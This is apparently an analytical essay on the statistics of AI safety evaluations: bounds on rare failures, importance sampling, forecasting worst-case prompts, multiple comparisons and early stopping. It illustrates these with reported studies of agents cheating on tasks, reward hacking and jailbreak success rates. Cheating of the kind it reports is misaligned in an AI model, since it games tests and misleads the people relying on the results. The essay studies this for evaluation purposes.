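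Their rule declares two models equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is unsafe for safety claims because a test with very few prompts gives an interval wide enough to contain almost any other, so poor data would count as evidence of equal safety. A sounder approach is to choose the largest acceptable difference between the models and check whether the whole interval for the difference is within that limit.

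#### Finding clusters automatically

When there is no record of which prompts are related, a program can group prompts with similar embeddings. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues did this in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) for four sets of attacks on two small language models, with 25 answers per prompt. They estimate that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

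Most of their intervals are narrower than conventional ones, although we would expect them to be wider. For one set of attacks on the model Mamba-2.8B, the conventional interval for the success rate was 22% to 40%, and theirs was 24% to 28%. This happens because their statistical model averages the success rates of the clusters in the test and includes only the uncertainty about each of those rates. It has no term for the different clusters that a new set of attacks would contain. The intervals therefore suit a claim about the attack types in the test, but are too narrow for a claim about new ones.

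The method also assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate, and it gives each cluster equal weight whatever its size. Equal weights can be sensible if near-copies of one attack fill half the test, but they change the quantity being estimated. The interval also depends on the embedding used to measure similarity. For another set of attacks, on the model Pythia-2.8B, one similarity measure gave an interval of 64% to 69% and another gave 70% to 76%. These don't overlap, so an evaluator who uses automatic clusters should report results for more than one similarity measure.

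Hierarchical models can also fail without any obvious sign. While preparing a simulation, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fitted a mixed model to yes-or-no data with weak clustering. The software estimated the variance between clusters as zero, and the results looked like those of a model without clusters. Computing Miller's clustered standard error alongside the model takes little effort and would catch this. If the model's interval is much narrower than the clustered one, the evaluator should find out which assumption explains the difference before publishing the model's interval.

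## Rare failures: what can be said when tests find few or none

A test that finds no failures gives an estimated failure rate of 0%, with a margin of error of zero under the usual formula. But a model that fails once in 1,000 answers on average has a 90% chance of passing a 100-answer test. An upper bound on the failure rate is easy to calculate but often too high to be reassuring. Newer methods are designed to measure rarer failures by using a less safe version of the model or extrapolating from near misses, but they depend on assumptions that can't be verified from a test with no failures.

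### The bound from a clean record

If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*. Doctors have long used it for complications that have not yet occurred, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

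| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a model gives 3,000 answers with no failures, its true failure rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

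When all $n$ trials succeed, the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is $0.05^{1/n}$. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies this bound to a system that translates written requirements into a formal engineering language. All 604 test cases ended without errors, so the success rate is at least 99.51% with 95% confidence, for cases like those in the test.

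These bounds are one-sided; the two-sided exact interval has a slightly higher upper limit, about $3.7/n$. The one-sided bound rises to about $4.7/n$ after one failure and $6.3/n$ after two. The bounds also assume that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only 60% of them, 3,000 answers without a flag give a bound of 0.17% instead of 0.10%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures how strongly a test with no failures favours one failure rate over another. On 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test, a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of no failures, and one that fails half as often has a 77% chance. The safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to produce this result, so the result barely distinguishes the two. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is almost 14. Even a single failure in 520 would then favour the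 safer model, because the other would fail about five times on average.

### Which trials count

If an evaluator asks 30 prompts 100 times each and none of the 3,000 answers fails, the bound of 0.1% is valid for the average failure probability of those 30 prompts. It holds even if some prompts are more likely to fail than others, because for a given average, seeing no failures is most likely when all the probabilities are equal.

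For new prompts, the bound can be almost a hundred times higher. If every prompt either always fails or never does, the 100 answers to a prompt count as one trial, and the bound is $1-0.05^{1/30}$, or 9.5%. This worst-case bound assumes only that the prompts are a random sample. If the 30 prompts are rewordings of ten templates, the number of trials falls to ten, and the bound rises to 26%.

An assumption about how failures cluster gives a lower figure. If failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, and two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.26, as in the earlier example of 200 prompts, the bound for new prompts is about 0.9%. But the evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because the results would look the same whether failures were spread evenly across prompts or concentrated in a few. The evaluator has to take it from another test and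 say so.

Published reports don't always make the unit clear. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers per prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so readers can't work out the rate per answer. For manual attacks, Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply.

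A test with no failures also gives no evidence about kinds of use that it leaves out. If one kind of request makes up almost none of the test but most of the deployed traffic, a model could fail on most real requests and still show no failures in the test. A larger sample from the same test distribution would not help much.

For agents, the conclusion also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Some evaluators divide a dangerous task into steps and test each one separately, starting the agent from a prepared state. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a four-step task on which an agent has failed all ten attempts at each step. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 if every failed attempt sends the agent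 back to the start, but only ten if the agent keeps the steps it has completed.

The record is consistent with a success probability of about 8.8% at every step. At that rate, four successes in a row would be very unlikely, but four in total would not. The calculation also assumes, and the test doesn't check, that a prepared state is at least as favourable to the agent as any state it reaches by itself, whatever has happened before.

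### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Repeated answers to the same prompts are the right data for a claim about those prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any special attack. They collected one greedy answer to each request and then 10,000 sampled answers at temperature 1.

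| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column grows with the number of samples, as does the share of refusals that flip, so it is not a failure rate. A request that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of producing at least one in this test. The 26% of requests for which Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answer may each still have a failure probability of up to 0.03%.

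The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. False alarms were probably rarer than that, because Olmo appeared to fail on only 17.9%. A rate above about two per 100,000 answers would have produced a higher share even if Olmo had never given a harmful answer. At that rate, false alarms could explain at most 18% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B, so most of its 74% probably reflects real failures, unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

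### Importance sampling

Taking 10,000 samples per request is expensive, and it still gives only about one harmful answer when the failure probability is 0.01%. *Importance sampling* draws answers from a *proposal model* that fails more often, and then corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues use a less safe version of the model under test. For a request $c$ and $k$ answers $x_1,\dots,x_k$ from the proposal model, the estimated failure probability is

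$$\hat p(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x_i\mid c)}{P_{\text{proposal}}(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the answer's *weight*. It is small when the answer is much less likely under the target model than under the proposal model.

If 500 of 1,000 answers from the proposal model are harmful and their weights average 0.0002, the weights sum to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated failure probability of 0.01%. This estimate uses 500 harmful answers, whereas 1,000 answers sampled from the target model would most likely have included none.

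Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is less informative for the rarest failures. It excluded requests that had no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, and even at a failure probability of 0.1%, the estimate from ordinary sampling has a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. Estimates far below 0.01%, such as the 5 in a trillion reported for one request to Phi-4, are therefore largely unchecked. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

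The most serious danger is a kind of failure that the proposal model rarely produces. The formula is correct on average as long as the proposal model can produce every answer that the target model can. But suppose the target model complies openly with a request once in 10,000 answers and gives away the same information inside a story once in 1,000. The proposal model, a less safe version of the target, complies openly half the time, so it tells such a story only once in 100,000 answers.

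In 99% of tests with 1,000 proposal answers, the story doesn't appear, and the estimate is about 0.01%, one eleventh of the true failure probability of 0.11%. In the other 1%, the story appears with a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 10%. The average over many tests is correct, but a single test will usually miss the story and give an estimate that is far too low. Its standard error will also look small, because the analyst calculates it from the weights of the answers that did appear.

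Angell and colleagues blend the target model into the proposal model, so the proposal can produce any answer the target can. But the blending happens token by token, so a long answer can still have a very large weight. A more cautious design would also draw some complete answers from the target model and compute the weights for the combined sample. If a tenth of the answers come from the target model, no weight can exceed ten. An evaluator should also report how much of the estimate comes from the few largest weights, although this can't reveal a kind of failure that never appeared in the sample.

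Even a perfect estimate for one request is a poor guide to similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards, and the estimated failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% under the riskiest rewording. Some of the very low estimates may be wrong for the reasons above, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers after far fewer samples.

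### When no example can be found

ARC, an AI alignment research organisation, uses the term *low-probability estimation* for finding the probability of a model behaviour that is too rare to see by ordinary sampling. Its summary of *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs* (2024) describes tests on small language models with one, two or four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next token, given random inputs from a known distribution. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model.

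Importance sampling over inputs gave the best estimates. *Activation extrapolation* was less accurate, though still better than ordinary sampling. It fits a probability distribution to the network's internal states or output scores on ordinary inputs, then calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the rare token.

ARC favours further work on activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find at least one example of the failure. For example, if a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret password and no search finds the password, importance sampling returns an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal states and could in principle still give a positive estimate, but that estimate is reliable only if the fitted distribution is accurate where there is no data. These experiments used single tokens and artificial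 inputs, so they don't show that either method works for long answers to realistic requests.

### Extrapolating between two versions of a model

A third method also uses a less safe version of the model but replaces the weights with a trend line. Pernice and Aranguri describe it in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). At each token, they combine the scores that the two versions give to the possible next tokens:

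$$u(\alpha) = \alpha\,u_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{less safe}}$$

The combined model is the less safe version at $\alpha = 0$ and the original at $\alpha = 1$. The method is to measure how often the combined model complies with a harmful request at several values of $\alpha$, keep the values where it complies less than half the time, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate. If compliance falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% as $\alpha$ rises from 0.6 to 0.7 to 0.8, extending the line to $\alpha = 1$ gives a predicted rate of 0.001% for the original model.

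They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using requests that the model had never complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to identify which of these requests it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. It also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe version directly as the proposal model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important.

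The score in this test was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. It depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were a hundred times too low. The result supports using the method to decide which prompts to examine more closely, but it doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are accurate or that intervals around them would have the right coverage.

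The prediction is likely to be somewhat too high. The procedure stops when it reaches a value of $\alpha$ with no compliant answers, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the last points on the line tend to be those where chance produced a compliant answer. If the true rate at some point is 0.5% and the evaluator takes 100 samples, the measured rate averages about 1.3% when it isn't zero. Overestimates like this at the end of the line make it too flat, which raises the prediction.

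The line will instead underestimate the failure rate if the original model can fail in a way that the less safe version doesn't, because the rate will stop falling as $\alpha$ approaches 1 while the line continues down. Pernice and Aranguri note that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold in other settings. Sampling the original model directly, even a few thousand times, would reveal a large underestimate.

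### Forecasting the worst prompt

These methods estimate failure probabilities for prompts that the evaluator already has. A deployed model will receive many more, and some will be riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use a test of, say, 1,000 prompts to predict the highest failure probability among 100,000. Their method has four steps.

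1. Estimate the failure probability $p_i$ of every test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which spreads out small probabilities and rises with risk.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of $m$ prompts, about one prompt in $m$ should reach the highest score, two in $m$ the second highest, and so on. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, where $S$ is the share of prompts that score at least $\psi$.
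4. Extend the line to $S = 1/n$ for a deployment of $n$ prompts, and convert the score back to a probability with $p = \exp(-e^{-\psi})$.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict events such as record floods. For many distributions, the logarithm of $S$ is close to linear among the highest values. In the following example, the first two rows come from a line fitted to 1,000 test prompts.

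| How rare the prompt is | Failure probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| One in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| One in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| One in a million | 6.5% | Forecast |

No prompt in this test fails more than about once in 10,000 answers, so an ordinary test would probably find no failures. Even so, the forecast is that a deployment with a million different prompts will include one that fails about 6.5% of the time. This forecast is fairly sensitive to the top scores. If the failure rate for the one-in-1,000 prompt were 0.02% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for the one-in-a-million prompt would be about 14%.

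Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

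The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 factors of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 factors of ten on average, or about 3,000 times. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small. In these tests, $p_i$ was usually the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but does not count other harmful answers. A smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of 0.17 factors of ten.

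The method gives a single forecast without an interval, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. Bootstrapping the test prompts would give an interval that accounts for noise in the ten highest scores, but not for the possibility that the trend stops being linear beyond them.

### Why the forecast can be too high or too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) separate the forecast's error into parts. The first is noise with a bias towards forecasts that are too high. The method treats the highest of $m$ scores as a one-in-$m$ event, but on a logarithmic scale it is on average rarer, closer to one in $1.8m$. This makes risk appear to rise faster with rarity than it does. In their example, which uses 44 test prompts to forecast for a deployment of 891 prompts, the average forecast would suit a deployment 2.7 times as large. Assigning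 rarity to the scores in other ways can remove this bias but not the noise.

The second part comes from the shape of the distribution. If the true relationship is curved, a straight line will be too high or too low depending on which way it curves, and more data from common prompts may not reveal the curve.

The third part arises when the test contains no examples of a rare, risky kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a model that had to keep a password secret. Prompts optimised by computer to extract the password made up 0.32% of all prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test misses them, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

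It is risky to assume that forecasts will err on the high side, which an earlier version of the work, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, described as typical and as the safer kind of error. In the current version, Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic messages that people had sent to a chatbot to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, a test of 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

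Different prompts may explain why this seems to conflict with the 34% that Jones and colleagues found. They generated all the prompts about a given substance from the same instruction, so those prompts probably resembled each other. Real messages cover many subjects and styles, so a small sample is more likely to miss the riskiest kind. A developer should therefore test the forecast on its own traffic, by using a small part of a large past sample to predict the highest score in the whole sample.

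Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast on their reworded requests by randomly assigning 30% of the 7,725 prompts to the test and the rest to a simulated deployment. The forecast was accurate, but nearly every request in the deployment also appeared in the test in other words. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings, but not whether it can predict the risk of new requests. To check that, a developer would have to put all rewordings of a request in either the test or the deployment.

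### How likely is a new kind of failure?

Developers can fix or prepare for failures they have seen, so they may care most about the chance of meeting a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of trials. If 40 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 2,000 sessions, the next session has about a 2% chance of showing a new kind.

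In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a 95% upper bound on the chance of seeing a new kind of failure. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. They tested it by resampling about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, in which an automated judge had found 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. The same number of sessions with no failures would have given a bound of 0.1%. The bound was higher for these agents because they failed often and in many different ways, so new kinds kept appearing.

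The bound depends on what counts as a new kind of failure. Merging similar failures into broader categories lowers the bound without making the agent safer, so developers should define the categories before testing. Each category should be narrow enough that a fix for one failure would also prevent the others in it. The method also needs test sessions that resemble deployment, or differ from it in ways the developer can measure and correct for. It can't bound the chance of failures that occur only in kinds of use the test never samples.

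## Many comparisons, free choices and early stopping in published safety claims

Li and colleagues' bound on new kinds of failure stays valid however often the developer checks it. Most intervals don't, because the usual formula assumes that the evaluator fixed the question, the settings and the number of answers before seeing any results. If the results influenced those decisions, the interval can be misleading even when the arithmetic is correct.

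### Reporting the striking result

Suppose 20 models each fail 4% of the time, and an evaluator tests each one on 1,000 independent prompts. The lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 2.9%. The usual interval for that model runs from 1.9% to 3.9%, which excludes its true rate. A reader who sees only this model's result can't tell that it was the lowest of 20.

Testing many behaviours or sentences also makes false positives more likely. If an update changes none of 20 behaviours, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests shows a significant change at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If each sentence in a 144-sentence chain of thought is tested at the same level, about seven would seem to affect the answer even if none did.

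The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 20 models, each interval then extends 3.02 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. The lowest scorer's interval becomes 1.3% to 4.5%, which includes the true rate. The intervals are 54% wider, and making them as narrow as before would take about 2.4 times as many prompts.

*Holm's correction* gives the same protection but can detect more real differences. It uses *p-values*. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and claims a difference for each until one exceeds its threshold. The chance of making any false claim is at most 5%.

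The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of accepted claims that are false. For $m$ tests, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and accepts the claims with the $k$ smallest p-values. It requires tests that are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

For example, suppose a laboratory tests ten behaviours after an update and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.04, plus four above 0.1. It would report six changes without a correction, five with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and three with the Holm correction.

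Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, and each would have been significant if tested alone. Only the overall scores were public, so the analysis could not pair the models' answers question by question. A paired test might have found these gaps significant.

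Correcting for multiple comparisons can make a safety test more likely to miss a real increase in harmful behaviour, so it is not always the cautious choice. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of detecting a certain rise in one harmful behaviour. If a company tests 20 behaviours and only that one has risen, Holm's correction cuts the chance to about 41%. The company could then truthfully report "no significant increase in any of 20 behaviours" because it had corrected for all 20. Corrections suit claims that a model is safer or that a behaviour is real. When searching for problems, it is better to accept more false alarms and retest whatever the first test flags.

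### Choosing the settings after seeing the results

Suppose a team can phrase a model's instructions in five ways. The true failure rate averages 5% across wordings, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The team tests each wording on 1,000 independent prompts, so each measured rate has a standard error of 0.7 points. It then publishes the lowest measured failure rate.

The published rate averages 3.6%, with a usual interval from 2.4% to 4.8%. If the team retested the same wording on new prompts, the result would average about 4.0%. So 0.4 points of the shortfall came from luck, and the other 1 point is a real difference between that wording and the average one.

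A *held-out set*, which the team doesn't look at until it has made all its choices, removes the luck but not the real difference. If the company will deploy the chosen wording, 4.0% is the rate it needs, but if users will write their own instructions, the held-out result measures the wrong rate. Holding back half of the prompts also makes the final interval 41% wider than using them all. Rewordings of one request must stay in the same half, and the set stops being useful once the team adjusts settings in response to its results.

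Fixing the plan in advance requires less data. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on cheating by AI agents, using six models and 20,111 agents. All 17 were *preregistered*, which means that the hypotheses and analysis were on record before the data came in. Preregistration prevents a researcher from quietly changing the outcome measure, but it doesn't determine which unit to resample when computing an interval. Some of these agents worked in networks of 256, where cheating spread between neighbours, so an interval for those results should be computed by resampling whole networks.

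When an evaluator finds something the plan didn't anticipate, it makes sense to report it as exploratory and confirm it on new prompts.

If several settings are reasonable, the evaluator can report the range of results across all of them, along with the interval for the main setting. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three prompts with increasingly strict warnings against cheating. The measured tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the warnings became stricter.

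The design amounts to one run for each combination of model, task and prompt, 1,518 in all, so the average is more reliable than the results for individual models and prompts. Four models cheated more under a stricter prompt, but with only 23 runs per model and prompt, some of those reversals could be due to chance.

Finding the full range can take a lot of computation. Five wordings, three temperatures and two judges make 30 combinations, though both judges can label the same answers, so the model needs to produce only 15 sets of answers. Changing one setting at a time takes seven sets but misses any effect that appears only when two settings change together. Sampling noise also widens the range. If seven settings had identical failure rates, the highest and lowest measured rates would still be about 2.7 standard errors apart on average.

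The limit on computation is one of the settings to vary when testing agents. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that raising this limit changes both the measured capability of agents and how fast the best models seem to improve. A single score measured under a tight limit can therefore make an agent look less dangerous than it is.

### Sampling until the answer looks clear

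Suppose two models have the same failure rate. An evaluator compares them after every 100 prompts and stops as soon as the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, or after 1,000 prompts. Checking ten times instead of once raises the chance of announcing a difference from 5% to about 19%. With no upper limit on the number of prompts, the evaluator would eventually announce one almost every time.

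Restarting a test causes a similar problem. If a model gives 299 answers without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing this test. If the developer makes a useless fix after each failed test and tries again, up to five tests in total, the chance of eventually passing rises to 22%. The final report should include the earlier tests.

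A *confidence sequence* allows unlimited checking. It gives an interval after every answer, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the target quantity, so the evaluator can stop at any time for any reason. One common version, for an estimate $\bar x$ from $n$ independent observations, is approximately

$$\bar x \pm \mathrm{SE}\,\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\rho}{n}\right)\ln\frac{n+\rho}{0.0025\,\rho}}$$

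where the evaluator chooses $\rho$ in advance to decide at which sample sizes the intervals are tightest. With $\rho=100$, the interval extends 3.66 standard errors either side after 100 observations, 3.04 after 1,000 and 3.27 after 10,000. At 1,000 it is therefore 55% wider than the usual interval. The formula relies on a normal approximation, so rare failures need a version designed for yes-or-no data.

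An evaluator who commits in advance to a few checks can use a narrower interval than one who may stop at any time. With five equally spaced checks, an interval of plus or minus 2.41 standard errors at each check keeps the overall chance of a false difference at 5%. This interval is wider than the one for a single check, but it lets the evaluator end a test early when a model is clearly unacceptable.

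AISI has released a tool called optstop with a different aim, to save computation. According to Pilditch, in *Knowing When to Stop*, it fits a hierarchical Bayesian model as results arrive, keeps sampling where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. *Knowing When to Stop* reports that optstop removed 57–97% of the planned trials in an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned repeats per item.

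Stopping when an estimate is precise is safer than stopping when it is favourable, but for failure rates the two overlap, because an estimate near zero looks precise. A prompt that fails 20% of the time gives only harmless answers in 33% of five-run tests. An evaluator who stopped after those five runs would record the prompt as safe. The tool reduces this risk by sharing information between items and by applying more caution to weak models, whose rare successes matter most. A safety team would need the same caution for strong models that rarely fail. The tool's intervals also depend on the prior and lack the coverage guarantee of a confidence sequence.

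### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists 20 models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which its agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

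Faisal adds that the scenarios come from 11 environments and Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If each of the 25 scenarios had one variant, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. A score of 4.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%, so some scenarios must have more than one variant. The article also describes 0.8% as a share of scenarios, which can't be right, since one scenario out of 25 is 4%.

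For Opus 5.5, Faisal gives an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. About 140 independent runs would produce an interval that wide. If Gray Swan made many more runs than that, it probably resampled whole scenarios, which is the right choice for a claim about new scenarios of the same kind. Resampling the 11 environments could give an even wider interval.

The next table assumes that the other models' scores are about as precise as this one. It uses the normal approximation, which is crude for a score as low as 0.8%.

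| Comparison | Difference | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 minus GPT-6.2 Astra | 3.3 points | −0.3 to 6.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon minus Claude Fable 5.2 | 3.9 points | −1.7 to 9.5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon minus GPT-6.2 Astra | 7.2 points | 2.5 to 11.9 |

Only the largest of these differences is clear. It remains significant after Holm's correction for three comparisons, but probably not after correction for all 190 pairs among the 20 models. A buyer who had already narrowed the choice to these three models needs to correct only for the three comparisons, while a journalist searching the whole list for contrasts needs to correct for all 190. Pairing the models by scenario might narrow the intervals.

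The data easily support the larger contrasts, such as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra against 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only for Gray Swan's own tasks and instructions, which stay the same in every run. Kouremetis's results suggest that a sterner instruction could change the rates considerably, and perhaps some of the ranks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge how similar the scenarios are.

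### The UK institute's cyber range

A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

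Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% lower bound of 78% on GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of success. For GPT-6 Astra, the bound is 76% from the completed runs, or 66% if the interrupted run counts as a failure. Leaving that run out was reasonable, and the word "completed" in the report lets readers check how much it matters.

These bounds apply to one network under fixed conditions. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Repeating the run doesn't vary any of this, so a claim about other well-defended networks rests on one trial. A single success gives a lower bound of only 5% on the share of such networks the model could break into.

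The result is still strong evidence of a dangerous capability, because one genuine success is enough to show that a model *can* do something. AISI had not planted a route into the network, so the models had to find their own. The data don't show how often an attack on a real company would work, and AISI says the results do not describe the models with their safeguards on.

News coverage was also selective. The headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a time that matches the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

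In AISI's tests on an easier range, Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an exact 95% interval of 7% to 65% for its completion rate. AISI's chart of progress on that range shades the area between each model's best and worst runs. This band tends to widen as runs are added, so it is not a confidence interval. Some models had ten runs throughout, while others had 15 for the first part of the chart and five for the rest. For equally variable models, a band from 15 runs would be about 1.5 times as wide as one from five.

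### Developers' reports and outside tests

A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, "saturated" because the model passed nearly all of them. Kouremetis points out that Anthropic reached this conclusion without an audit for cheating. In the 22-model study, models given no warning passed 41.5% of attempts on average. However, 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching for published solutions, which left only 26.1% of attempts as genuine solutions.

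The 37.1% is an average over many models, so it doesn't establish how often Opus 4.6 cheated on Cybench. Earlier audits found much less cheating, including one by NIST that found it in 0.3% of logs. But a pass rate shows only how often the model produced the expected answer. Even with a thousand runs per task, the interval would apply only to the pass rate, and someone would still have to read the transcripts to learn how many passes were real solutions.

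*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 small hacking challenges at least once. Like the share of prompts that flip, this count rises with the number of attempts. It is useful evidence of what the model can do over repeated attempts, provided the reader knows how many it had.

Irregular's average success rates are easier to compare. On a test using real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy, 30% of medium and 39% of hard challenges, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better at all three levels, so the improvement is unlikely to come from picking one favourable comparison. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, above hard. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the levels contain too few challenges, or sort them too roughly, for the exact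 percentages to be reliable.

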